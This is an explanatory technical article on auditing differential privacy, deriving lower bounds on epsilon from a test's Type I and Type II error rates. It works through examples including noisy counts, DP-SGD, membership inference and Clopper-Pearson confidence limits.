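# Lower Bounds on the Differential Privacy Parameter Epsilon from the Error Rates of a Test

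## What differential privacy promises and what an audit estimates

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the published result of a computation can reveal about any one person whose data went into it. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea, describes a trusted server that adds random noise to the true answer to a query and releases only the noisy result. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census release, and Google uses it for next-word prediction models, according to the survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025).

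The strength of the protection depends mostly on one number, epsilon, with smaller values giving stronger protection. A mathematical proof gives an upper bound on epsilon, and an experiment can give a lower bound by measuring how often a specific test mistakes one dataset for another.

### The definition

A *mechanism* is a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and releases an output, such as a single noisy number or a trained neural network. Two datasets, D0 and D1, are *neighbouring* if they differ in one person's record. Usually D1 is D0 with one record added. Some authors instead swap one record for another. Annamalai and colleagues point out that this typically makes the guarantee about twice as strong, since a swap is a removal plus an addition. Epsilons under the two conventions are therefore not directly comparable.

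A mechanism M satisfies (epsilon, delta)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D1) in S] ≤ e^epsilon × Pr[M(D0) in S] + delta

and the same holds with D0 and D1 exchanged. The probabilities come only from the mechanism's own random choices. The definition makes no assumption about where the data came from or what an attacker already knows.

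Epsilon limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At epsilon = 0.1 no output can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with a person's record as without it; at epsilon = 2 the factor is about 7.4. Delta is an additive allowance on top of this limit. It has to be very small, because a mechanism with delta equal to one over the number of records could publish one randomly chosen person's complete record and still comply.

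Suppose a hospital wants to publish a noisy count of the patients in a study who have diabetes. The count is 100 in D0 and 101 in D1, which contains one more diabetic patient. The mechanism adds noise from the Laplace distribution with scale 1, whose density at x is ½e^(−|x|). For any published value z, the density is ½e^(−|z−100|) under D0 and ½e^(−|z−101|) under D1. The exponents differ by at most 1, so the densities differ by at most a factor of e. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the same argument covers every neighbouring pair, and the mechanism satisfies the definition with epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.

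Most audits examine a far more complicated mechanism, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which is the standard way to train neural networks privately. At each step, ordinary training takes a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one (the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises its error on that example fastest). It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters the opposite way. The form of DP-SGD that *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) made practical adds two operations to each step. It first clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed length C to that length, which limits how far any single example can move the model. Then it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation sigma × C to the sum of the clipped gradients. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant,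 combines the privacy loss from all the steps into an epsilon for the whole run.

### A ceiling from proof and a floor from experiment

For the noisy count, a few lines of algebra give epsilon exactly. No derivation that short works for ten thousand noisy steps on overlapping random batches. The accountant instead returns an upper bound, the *claimed epsilon*. If the analysis and the code are right, the true epsilon (the smallest value for which the definition holds at the given delta) is at most the claimed epsilon, and it can be much lower.

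It is hard to know from the proof alone how far the true epsilon lies below the proven bound. Abadi and colleagues work through a run of 10,000 steps that samples 1% of the data at each step, with sigma = 4 and delta = 0.00001. The best earlier theorem gave epsilon ≈ 9.34. Their new accountant gave 1.26 for the same run, so the difference comes entirely from the proof. If an attacker starts from even odds on whether a record is in the data, an epsilon of 9.34 allows a correct guess 99.99% of the time, and an epsilon of 1.26 allows about 78%. Someone relying on the older bound would have thought the run gave almost no protection. The newer figure is also an upper bound, so the true epsilon could be lower still.

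One reason to find a lower bound on epsilon is to see how far a better proof could reduce the upper bound. If an experiment shows that epsilon is at least 1.1 and a proof shows that it is at most 1.26, there is little point in looking for a better proof. If the experiment shows only that epsilon is at least 0.1, a better proof might still reduce the upper bound substantially.

The other reason is that the ceiling may be wrong. A proof covers the algorithm on paper, and the code people run may differ from it. Abadi and colleagues mention one such gap. Their analysis assumes that each example enters a batch independently at random, but in practice programmers shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches for efficiency. Plainer mistakes are common too. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found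 13 violations. They attribute most failures in practice to the code around the noise-adding routines, where, for example, a program may use a wrong figure for how much one person can change a result, or scale the noise to the wrong level. Their method inspects the running program, so it isn't an error-rate test, but the violations are good evidence that a claimed epsilon is worth checking. Some published algorithms also fail to give the privacy they claim. Annamalai and colleagues cite two manual analyses of the sparse vector technique, a standard way of answering many threshold questions privately, which found that most versions in circulation were not differentially private at all.

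A *privacy audit* is an experiment that estimates a lower bound on a mechanism's true epsilon. If the lower bound is above the claimed epsilon, there is an error in the code or the proof, but the audit does not show which. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* that an outside auditor could also check that a company has not deployed weaker privacy, by accident or on purpose, than a regulator or a data protection agreement requires.

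### The distinguishing game

Differential privacy limits how different a mechanism's outputs on D0 and D1 can look, so an auditor tests it by trying to tell them apart. The auditor picks a dataset D0 and adds a *canary*, a record made for the audit, to get D1. The auditor then runs the mechanism on one of the two datasets and computes a single number, the *score*, from the output. The auditor guesses D1 if the score is at or above a chosen *threshold*, and D0 otherwise.

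The auditor can use any score computed from a mechanism's output, because calculations on the output cannot weaken its privacy guarantee. The auditor can also use any canary, however unusual, because the definition must hold for every neighbouring pair.

This is a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the input was D0. A Type I error, or false positive, is a guess of D1 when the input was D0, and its probability is alpha. A Type II error, or false negative, is a guess of D0 when the input was D1, and its probability is beta. The definition of differential privacy limits which pairs of alpha and beta a test can achieve, so if a test achieves a given pair, epsilon must be at least ln((1 − beta − delta)/alpha).

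In the noisy count example, the score is the published number itself. With the threshold at 100.5, halfway between the two true counts, alpha and beta are both 30.3%, and the formula gives epsilon ≥ 0.83. With the threshold at 101, alpha falls to 18.4% while beta rises to 50%. This test makes more mistakes overall, yet it gives epsilon ≥ 1, which is the exact value. The most accurate test therefore doesn't always give the best bound. The bound depends on how often the test guesses D1 correctly relative to how often it does so falsely, so a test that seldom guesses D1 can still give a very good bound.

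Suppose a programmer has made the noise slightly too small, with scale 5/6, so that the true epsilon is 1.2 while the documentation still lists it as 1. At a threshold of 100.5, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.97, which is below 1, so the audit finds nothing wrong. At 101 it gives 1.2, which is above 1 and reveals the error. The first audit is still correct, since epsilon is at least 0.97, but its test was too weak to find the problem.

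This asymmetry governs everything that follows. A good test proves that epsilon is large. A poor test proves nothing about privacy, because a better test may exist that nobody has tried. (In a real audit the auditor also has to estimate alpha and beta from a limited number of runs, which is why the bound comes with a confidence level.)

### Membership inference on trained models

When the mechanism is a training algorithm, the game becomes *membership inference*, which means guessing from a trained model whether a particular record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) did this by training "shadow" models that imitate the target. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, and so can learn how a model's outputs on its training records differ from its outputs on other records. A much simpler score is the model's loss,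 or error, on the record. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests that the record was included.

Attacks on ordinary models usually use these methods in a slightly different game. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which a challenger draws a dataset at random, trains a model, and then gives the attacker either a random training record or a fresh one. The attacker's success is averaged over records and datasets. The audit that Dorseuil and colleagues describe holds the dataset and the canary fixed and trains many times with fresh noise, so all the randomness comes from the mechanism. This matches the comparison in the definition of differential privacy and lets the auditor search for the worst case.

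Carlini and colleagues also showed that an attack's average success can be misleading. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. The simple loss attack guessed membership correctly 60% of the time, against 50% for chance. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. With the threshold set so that alpha was 0.1%, it identified no members. Their own attack compares the loss with what models trained with and without the record typically produce, and it found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low alpha. The earlier attacks would have made models look more private than they were.

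Language models also looked safer than they were, partly because the attacks on them were weak. Earlier work had mostly found that membership inference on these models was close to guessing. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models of up to a billion parameters and ran a strong attack that had previously required too much compute at that scale. The attack did better than guessing, but a random member outscored a random non-member less than 70% of the time.

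The starkest case I know of is in an audit of DP-SGD itself, so it is worth stating carefully.

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, ran an existing attack against training that clipped gradients but added no noise. Clipping alone carries no formal guarantee, so no finite epsilon was provable for this run. Yet the attack produced a lower bound of at most 0.11 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, which could be mistaken for evidence of excellent privacy. They then designed an attack that copes better with clipping, but wrote that it is "hopeless to try to anticipate all future attacks". They compare auditing to cryptanalysis, where failed attempts to break a cipher build some trust in it but do not prove it secure.

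An audit's confidence level accounts for sampling error, but not for a poor choice of canary or score. Annamalai and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that if the auditor fails to refute a guarantee, programmers and clients can be assured at some level of confidence that the implementation satisfies it. They correct this elsewhere in the same survey, noting that an audit loose enough to pass an implementation that leaks twice what it should is not much use for finding bugs.

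### Notation

From here on, alpha is the Type I error rate, beta is the Type II error rate, and gamma is the permitted probability that a reported bound is wrong. The confidence level is 1 − gamma, so a gamma of 0.05 means 95% confidence. Dorseuil and colleagues use the same notation.

Many other papers use different notation. Jagielski and colleagues write alpha for the permitted probability of a wrong bound. Annamalai and colleagues use alpha for the confidence level in their auditing algorithm and write P_FA and P_MD (for "false alarm" and "missed detection") for the two error rates. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), alpha and beta are the error rates, but gamma is the confidence level, so a gamma of 0.95 there corresponds to 0.05 here. *UniAud* (2025), a paper on auditing with one training run, uses beta for an error rate and also, in 1 − beta, as part of the confidence level.

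## 2008 to 2015: From the definition of privacy to the formula for epsilon

The formula for epsilon goes back to a theorem about hypothesis tests in Wasserman and Zhou's *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, posted in 2008 and published in 2010. Differential privacy came from computer science, and Wasserman and Zhou wanted to explain it to statisticians, so they asked how well someone could use the released output to test a hypothesis about one person's record.

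The tester knows how the mechanism works and which distribution the records came from. The null hypothesis is that one particular record has the value s, and the alternative is that it has the value t. The tester chooses the *level*, the highest acceptable Type I error rate, and wants as much *power* as possible, where power is 1 − beta, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false.

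Their Theorem 2.4 covers mechanisms that satisfy the definition with delta = 0, known as *pure* differential privacy. For such a mechanism, any test with level alpha has power at most alpha × e^epsilon. (They write alpha for the privacy parameter and gamma for the level.) If epsilon is 0.1, a test that rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time can reject a false one at most about 5.5% of the time. A tester who ignored the output and rejected at random 5% of the time would do almost as well.

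The proof is short:

1. Let M0(B) be the probability that the output falls in a set B when the record is s, and M1(B) the same probability when the record is t. The other records are random in both cases.
2. Whatever values the other records take, the two datasets differ in one record, so the definition of privacy applies to them. Averaging over the other records keeps the inequality, which gives M1(B) ≤ e^epsilon × M0(B) for every set B.
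3. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the most powerful test at a given level computes how much more likely the output is under t than under s, and rejects the null hypothesis when this *likelihood ratio* exceeds a cut-off.
4. Take B to be the set of outputs whose ratio exceeds the cut-off. Then M1(B) is the power and M0(B) is at most alpha, so the power is at most e^epsilon × alpha.

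The limit depends on the lemma less than it seems to. Step 2 holds for every set B, so the limit applies to any rejection rule, good or bad. The lemma is more useful to an auditor, because it identifies the likelihood ratio as the best possible score, though the auditor may not be able to compute it.

As stated, the theorem requires delta = 0, which excludes Gaussian noise and therefore DP-SGD. Its upper bound on power, alpha × e^epsilon, also becomes uninformative when epsilon is large. At epsilon = 4 and a level of 5%, the bound is 2.7, but power cannot exceed 1.

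Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, closed both gaps. Their Theorem 2.1 states that a mechanism is (epsilon, delta)-differentially private if and only if every test on every pair of neighbouring datasets satisfies both

alpha + e^epsilon × beta ≥ 1 − delta

and

e^epsilon × alpha + beta ≥ 1 − delta.

Alpha and beta therefore cannot both be small. Kairouz and colleagues derived these limits on the errors from epsilon to work out how privacy degrades when people query the same data repeatedly. An auditor works in the opposite direction, using the errors to derive a lower bound on epsilon.

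### Deriving the bound

Let S be the set of outputs for which the auditor guesses D1. A false positive happens when the input was D0 and the output lands in S, so alpha = Pr[M(D0) in S]. The auditor correctly guesses D1 when the input was D1 and the output lands in S, so 1 − beta = Pr[M(D1) in S]. Now put S into the definition of differential privacy:

Pr[M(D1) in S] ≤ e^epsilon × Pr[M(D0) in S] + delta.

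Replace the two probabilities with their new names:

1 − beta ≤ e^epsilon × alpha + delta.

Move delta to the left and divide by alpha, which has to be above zero:

(1 − beta − delta)/alpha ≤ e^epsilon.

Take logarithms:

epsilon ≥ ln((1 − beta − delta)/alpha).

This is the main formula. There is a mirror formula because the definition also holds with the datasets exchanged, and for every set of outputs, including the complement of S (the outputs for which the auditor guesses D0). Use both facts at once:

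Pr[M(D0) not in S] ≤ e^epsilon × Pr[M(D1) not in S] + delta.

The probability on the left is 1 − alpha and the one on the right is beta. The same algebra gives

epsilon ≥ ln((1 − alpha − delta)/beta).

Geng and Viswanath (2013), in *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy*, write out the two inequalities line by line in this way. The derivation does not depend on the mechanism or on how the auditor chose S.

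The definition yields two more inequalities, one from S with the datasets exchanged and one from the complement of S without the exchange. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues list all four in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a guide to the privacy guarantees of the 2020 US census. The extra two matter only for a test that does worse than random guessing, with alpha + beta above 1. An auditor with such a test can reverse its guesses and use the two formulas above.

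Either formula can give a negative lower bound, which adds no information because epsilon is never below zero. The usual statement therefore takes the largest of the main formula, the mirror formula and 0, as *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) does.

The larger value is also the same whichever hypothesis is the null. Here the null hypothesis is that the canary is absent, while *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the hypothesis that the person's record is present. Switching the null hypothesis swaps alpha and beta, which only swaps the two formulas.

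### An example with known error rates

Suppose an auditor knows that a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time (alpha = 0.05) and misses the canary 40% of the time (beta = 0.4), and that delta is 0.00001.

The main formula gives ln(0.59999/0.05) = ln(11.9998), or about 2.48. The mirror formula gives ln(0.94999/0.4) = ln(2.375), or about 0.865. Both are valid lower bounds, so the auditor reports the larger, 2.48.

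For any test that beats guessing by more than delta, the larger bound has the smaller error rate in its denominator. A test with alpha = 0.4 and beta = 0.05 would give the same two numbers in the opposite order. Auditors often look for tests with a very small alpha and accept a large beta, so most of them use the main formula.

The bound also depends on the delta the auditor chooses. With the same test and delta = 0.1, the main formula gives ln(0.5/0.05), or about 2.30. With delta = 0.5 it gives about 0.69, and from delta = 0.55 upwards it gives no positive bound. A mechanism has a different epsilon for each delta, and one test bounds all of them from below. Kifer and colleagues complain that many articles report only one (epsilon, delta) pair for a mechanism, and compare this to studying an elephant through one hair on its tail.

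Kifer and colleagues also used the inequalities in the other direction, to tabulate the highest power that pure differential privacy allows. At a significance level of 5%, the limit is 5.5% for epsilon = 0.1, 13.6% for epsilon = 1, about 37% for epsilon = 2 and 98.3% for epsilon = 4. (Their table gives 0.820 for epsilon = 0.5, a misprint for 0.082.) The figure for epsilon = 4 comes from the inequality behind the mirror formula, which still gives a limit when alpha × e^epsilon exceeds 1. The 98.3% limit applies to the worst mechanism that the guarantee permits, one that uses its whole privacy allowance to expose a single person.

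### The privacy region

The two formulas are easier to compare on a square with alpha along the bottom and beta up the side, both running from 0 to 1. Every test on a given pair of datasets is a point in this square. A perfect test is at the bottom left, where both error rates are zero. Someone who ignores the output and guesses D1 with probability p has alpha = p and beta = 1 − p, so random guessing covers the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, and useful tests lie below it.

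Kairouz and colleagues call the set of points that the two inequalities allow the *privacy region*. Below the diagonal, it has two straight edges. The steep edge starts on the left side of the square, at alpha = 0 and beta = 1 − delta, and falls with slope −e^epsilon. The shallow edge continues with slope −e^(−epsilon) to the bottom of the square at alpha = 1 − delta. The edges meet where alpha and beta both equal (1 − delta)/(1 + e^epsilon). The region's mirror image above the diagonal contains the tests that do worse than guessing.

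*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the lower boundary as one function. The smallest beta that the guarantee allows at a given alpha is the largest of 0, 1 − delta − e^epsilon × alpha, and e^(−epsilon) × (1 − delta − alpha). This is a trade-off function, a tool that later audits use heavily.

When epsilon and delta are both 0, the two edges lie on the diagonal and a tester can do no better than random guessing. At epsilon = 1 and delta = 0, the corner is at (0.269, 0.269). At epsilon = 4 it is at (0.018, 0.018), and the region fills almost the whole square. A tester who starts from even odds guesses most accurately at the corner. Abadi and colleagues proved an epsilon of 1.26 for their example run, which puts the corner at about 0.22 for each error and limits such a tester to 78% correct guesses.

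In this picture, the bound from the main formula is the logarithm of the steepness of the line from (0, 1 − delta), where the steep edge starts, to the point for the auditor's test. For the test with alpha = 0.05 and beta = 0.4, the line drops 0.59999 while it moves 0.05 to the right, so its steepness is about 12 and the bound is ln(12), or about 2.48. A region with a smaller epsilon would have a shallower edge, so the test's point would lie outside it.

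Delta matters mainly near the sides of the square. If delta is 0, the steep edge starts at the top left, so a test that never gives a false positive can never give a true positive either. If delta is above 0, the edge starts slightly lower, and a test with alpha = 0 can have a power of up to delta. Such a test relies on outputs that can occur with D1 but never with D0. Kifer and colleagues warn that delta is often misread as the probability that the ratio between the two output probabilities exceeds e^epsilon. Further from the sides, a tiny delta has little effect, and setting it to 0 in the worked example changes the bound only in the fifth decimal place.

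Some mechanisms reach the corner of their region. In *randomised response*, a person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^epsilon/(1 + e^epsilon), and otherwise gives the opposite answer. At epsilon = 1 the answer is true 73.1% of the time. A tester who takes this answer as true has alpha = beta = 0.269, which is the corner, and both formulas give exactly 1. Mixing this test with fixed guesses reaches every other point on the two edges, so no mechanism with the same epsilon allows a tester lower error rates. Cadir, Najib and Shkel (2026) build their proofs on this property in *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints*.

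For the noisy count of diabetic patients, by contrast, any threshold of 101 or more gives a point on the steep edge, and any threshold of 100 or less gives a point on the shallow edge. Thresholds in between give points inside the region. The most accurate test of the noisy count uses the halfway threshold, 100.5, so its point is not at the corner and it gave a bound of only 0.83.

When a mechanism is used repeatedly, accuracy is an even poorer guide to the bound. If a person gives two independent randomised responses to the same question, each with epsilon = 1, the epsilon for the two answers together is 2. A tester who looks only at the first answer has alpha = beta = 0.269, which gives a bound of 1. A tester who guesses "yes" only if both answers are yes has alpha = 0.072 and beta = 0.466. The bound is then ln(0.534/0.072) = 2, the exact epsilon for the two answers.

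The two testers are equally accurate, because alpha + beta is 0.538 for both. The composition theorem of Kairouz and colleagues explains why they can be equally accurate and still give different bounds on epsilon. The exact region of possible error rates for two answers is the region for epsilon = 2 with its corner cut off along the line alpha + beta = 0.538. No test of the two answers can have a smaller alpha + beta, but an auditor can lower alpha and raise beta along that line until the bound on epsilon reaches 2.

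### What one test on one pair can prove

The theorem of Kairouz and colleagues is an "if and only if" statement, and an audit uses only one direction of it. If a mechanism is (epsilon, delta)-differentially private, then every test on every pair of neighbouring datasets satisfies the two inequalities, so a single test that violates either inequality refutes the guarantee. The other direction would prove that a mechanism is private, but it requires the inequalities to hold for all tests on all pairs, and nobody can run all of them.

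A computer can run every test on one pair of datasets if the mechanism is small enough. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy* (Balle, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) plots the error rates for a mechanism that publishes three bits and flips each with probability 0.34. This mechanism has 8 possible outputs, so there are only 256 possible sets S of outputs to check. A neural network has millions of parameters, and nobody can list its possible outputs, let alone the sets of them. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) therefore calls the exact calculation, a maximum over all pairs and all decision rules, clearly intractable in general.

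Even the best possible test can miss a privacy violation if the auditor picks the wrong pair of datasets. Suppose the hospital's program has a bug that makes it skip the noise and publish exactly 0 when the true count is 0. An auditor who compares counts of 100 and 101 will find a bound of exactly 1, which matches the documentation. No test on those two datasets can find a higher bound, because the program satisfies epsilon = 1 on them. But if the auditor compares counts of 0 and 1, the published number is always 0 in the first case and is 0 with probability zero in the second. A test that checks whether the number is 0 therefore has an alpha and beta of 0, so no finite epsilon holds.

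### Reducing the output to a single score

An auditor rarely applies a test to the full output of a mechanism. In the formal analysis of DP-SGD, the output is the entire sequence of models from the first training step to the last. The loss-based score that Dorseuil and colleagues describe reduces these millions of numbers to one, the last model's loss on the canary, and a threshold then turns that loss into a yes or a no.

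This can lose information, but the bound stays valid because differential privacy is preserved under *post-processing*. A calculation that uses only the output of a differentially private mechanism is itself differentially private, with the same epsilon and delta. Wasserman and Zhou prove this in one line for pure differential privacy. If h is the calculation, the score h(output) falls in a set B exactly when the output falls in the set of all outputs that h maps into B. The definition of differential privacy applies to that set, so the same guarantee holds for B. The argument also works with delta.

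Kairouz and colleagues prove a stronger version, the *data-processing inequality*, for any pair of datasets. Someone who has the full output can compute the score and run any test that uses it. Reducing the output to a score can therefore shrink the region of achievable error rates, but cannot enlarge it.

How much it shrinks depends on the score. Suppose the auditor of the noisy count uses the distance between the published number and 100.5 as the score. The two true counts, 100 and 101, are equally far from 100.5, so this distance has the same distribution in both cases. Every threshold therefore gives a bound of 0, which is true but useless because epsilon is always at least 0.

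Now suppose the auditor instead rounds the published number to the nearest ten and guesses D1 when the result is 110 or more. The published number must then be above 105, which happens with probability 0.34% under D0 and 0.92% under D1. The ratio is e and the bound is exactly 1, so rounding does not weaken the bound in principle. But this event is rare under both, which makes its probabilities harder to estimate.

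Post-processing also explains why an auditor can choose how much of the mechanism's output to use. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversary Instantiation* that the standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes an attacker sees every intermediate model, although most deployments release only the final one. An audit of the final model alone still gives a valid lower bound on the epsilon of the full sequence, but a high bound from the intermediate models may not hold for an attacker who sees only the final one.

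Balle and colleagues show that the last reduction, to a yes or a no, does not throw away too much for (epsilon, delta)-differential privacy, as long as the auditor finds the right yes-or-no rule. The definition compares the probabilities of one set of outputs at a time, and every yes-or-no rule corresponds to such a set. The paper also shows that this is a special feature of the definition. No test with a fixed number of possible answers fully recovers Rényi divergence, a different measure of the distance between two distributions that privacy accountants often use as an intermediate step.

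### No bound, large bounds and rare events

The main formula gives no bound when the power of the test, 1 − beta, is at most delta, because the numerator is then zero or negative and the logarithm is undefined. This makes sense because delta alone allows the mechanism to produce tell-tale outputs that often. If the power is above delta but below alpha + delta, the logarithm is negative and the bound is 0. Both formulas give a positive bound exactly when alpha + beta is below 1 − delta, which means that the test's point in the picture lies more than delta below the diagonal.

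At the other extreme, the formula can give a large bound for a test that almost never detects the canary. A test with alpha = 0.0001 and a power of 0.01 misses the canary 99% of the time, and if the canary is present half the time, it guesses correctly only 50.5% of the time. But it guesses D1 a hundred times as often when the canary is present as when it is absent, so with delta = 0.00001 the bound is ln(0.00999/0.0001), or about 4.6. A test with alpha = beta = 0.1 guesses correctly 90% of the time but gives a bound of only 2.2.

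This follows from the purpose of the definition. Wasserman and Zhou stress that differential privacy compares probabilities by their ratio to protect rare cases. Suppose a mechanism exposes one person in a hundred almost beyond doubt and reveals nothing about the rest. An average over everyone would make it look harmless, but the ratio would be large for the exposed person.

The noise in the 2020 census data shows the effect in a real release. Kifer and colleagues simulated the best possible test, drawing a million samples under each hypothesis. Its power was 0.84 at alpha = 0.10, 0.74 at alpha = 0.05 and 0.49 at alpha = 0.01. If delta is small enough to ignore, the main formula turns these into bounds of about 2.1, 2.7 and 3.9. The bounds differ only because the threshold changes, since the mechanism and the score are the same in all three cases. With Gaussian noise, the bound would grow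 without limit as alpha shrinks if delta were 0. A positive delta stops the growth because the power eventually falls towards delta.

The most extreme case is alpha = 0. Suppose the hospital adds a random whole number from −5 to 5 to its count, with all eleven values equally likely. If the true count is 100, the published number is never above 105. If the true count is 101, it is 106 one time in eleven. So for any delta below 1/11, no finite epsilon is large enough, but for delta = 1/11, epsilon = 0 is enough. Geng and Viswanath show that uniform noise of this kind is optimal for a count when epsilon = 0.

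All this assumes that the auditor knows alpha and beta exactly. Counting errors over a number of runs gives only estimates, and the difference matters most when the events are rare. In an example from *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), an attack identifies one true positive in N attempts and makes no false positives. The observed power is 1/N and the observed alpha is 0, so if 1/N is larger than delta, the formula gives an infinite epsilon. But two more attempts could produce one false positive and one miss. Both observed rates would then be 1/(N + 1), and the bound would fall from infinity to zero.

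## 2018 to 2020: Attaching statistical confidence to the bound

A count of 50 false positives in 1,000 runs could easily come from a test with a true alpha of 4% or 6%, so the bound on epsilon is uncertain too. In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues published the standard remedy, which replaces each counted error rate with an upper confidence limit. The reported lower bound then exceeds the true epsilon in at most a chosen fraction of audits.

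### Testing privacy before 2020

*Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that looks for bugs in small algorithms such as the sparse vector technique. The program runs an algorithm many times on pairs of short inputs, such as the query answers [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] and [2, 1, 1, 1, 1], and counts how often the output lands in each of many candidate sets. It picks the pair and the set that most strongly suggest a violation, then tests only that choice on fresh runs.

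The null hypothesis is the privacy claim that the set is at most e^epsilon times as likely under one input as under the other. The program keeps each hit under the first input with probability e^(−epsilon). If the ratio is exactly e^epsilon, the number kept has the same distribution as the number of hits under the second input. The program can then compare the two counts with Fisher's exact test, a classical test of two proportions. For every incorrect algorithm that Ding and colleagues tried, the program found a counterexample within seconds. But it handles only pure differential privacy, and they expected it to miss violations that occur very rarely.

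In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) studied whether a tester can confirm a privacy claim by choosing datasets and seeing random outputs, with no other knowledge of the algorithm. They proved that no finite number of runs is enough to verify pure differential privacy. With a positive delta the number is finite, but it grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the error the tester will tolerate in delta. If that error is 10^−8, the tester needs on the order of 10^16 runs on each dataset.

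They also proved that verifying a guarantee is as hard as breaking it. If r runs on each dataset are enough to verify the guarantee, then any algorithm that clearly falls short of it has a pair of neighbouring datasets that someone could tell apart using r outputs. Good privacy means that telling neighbouring datasets apart takes many outputs, so only weak guarantees can be verified with few runs. A lower bound on epsilon avoids this problem because it needs only one successful test on one pair.

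Researchers who attacked trained models already had a form of lower bound on epsilon. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) defines an attack's *advantage* as its power minus alpha, and proves that pure differential privacy limits the advantage to e^epsilon − 1. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) used membership inference to measure how much privately trained models leak. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues tightened the limit on the advantage in *That which we call private* (2019) and inverted it to get a lower bound on epsilon. Another lower bound uses the accuracy of an attacker who starts from even odds. This accuracy cannot exceed e^epsilon/(1 + e^epsilon), so epsilon is at least ln(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)).

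These formulas are valid, but they discard information, because they depend only on the sum of alpha and beta. For the test in the last section, with alpha = 0.05, beta = 0.4 and delta = 0.00001, the advantage is 0.55 and the accuracy is 77.5%:

| Lower bound on epsilon | Value |
|---|---|
| ln(1 + advantage) | 0.44 |
| ln((1 − delta)/(1 − advantage)) | 0.80 |
| ln(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)) | 1.24 |
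| ln((1 − beta − delta)/alpha) | 2.48 |

The loss was large in practice. For their least noisy model, Erlingsson and colleagues had an upper bound on epsilon of 100 and an attack with a power of 8.9% at an alpha of 5%. They reported a lower bound of 0.05, while the main formula gives 0.58 for the same two rates.

All of these numbers are also point estimates, with no allowance for chance. On one task, Jagielski and colleagues averaged over 10 models with 1,000 samples each and got a bound of 0.04 from the accuracy formula, which corresponds to an accuracy of 51%. For a single model, the standard error of the accuracy would be about 1.6 percentage points, so guessing could easily produce 51% on one model.

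Point estimates from the main formula can be infinite, because an observed error rate can be zero by chance. Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Picture the Epsilon*, trained classifiers to tell apart the outputs of mechanisms that ignored their input, so the true epsilon was 0. For each classifier, they applied the formula to the observed error rates at every threshold and kept the largest value, which was infinite for 897 of the 1,440 classifiers.

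### The Clopper-Pearson bound

Jagielski and colleagues took their correction from a 1934 paper by Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson. If a test has a true error rate of p, the number of errors it makes in n independent runs follows a binomial distribution. When the auditor observes x errors, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which x or fewer errors would occur with some small probability, say 2.5%. A larger p would make so few errors even less likely, so the auditor rules out any value above the bound.

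The bound is too low at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the true p is. It is too low only when the count is so small that p would produce that count or a lower one less than 2.5% of the time. Together, these counts therefore have a probability of at most 2.5%.

Software computes the upper bound in one step, as a quantile of a Beta distribution. Each run can be simulated by drawing a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and counting an error if the number is at most p. Then n runs have at most x errors exactly when the (x + 1)th smallest number is above p. That number follows the distribution Beta(x + 1, n − x). The upper bound is the value that it exceeds 2.5% of the time, which is the distribution's 97.5% quantile.

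If a test makes no errors in n runs, the upper bound on its error rate p can be calculated without software. The probability of no errors is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to 0.025 gives a bound of 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. A test with no errors in 1,000 runs could still have an error rate of 0.37%.

The Clopper-Pearson bound is exact in the sense that its guarantee holds for any number of runs, without a normal approximation. However, *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2022) notes that the bound usually holds more often than its stated confidence level, which makes the resulting privacy estimates too cautious.

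### From two error rates to one bound

The procedure that Jagielski and colleagues call Algorithm 2 works as follows when the two datasets differ in one record:

1. Choose the two datasets, the score, the threshold, the number of runs T and the permitted probability of a wrong bound, gamma.
2. Run the mechanism T times on D0 and T times on D1, with fresh randomness each time. Count the false positives and the false negatives.
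3. Compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on alpha and another on beta, each with a probability of at most gamma/2 of being too low.
4. Put the two upper bounds into the formula for epsilon in place of alpha and beta.

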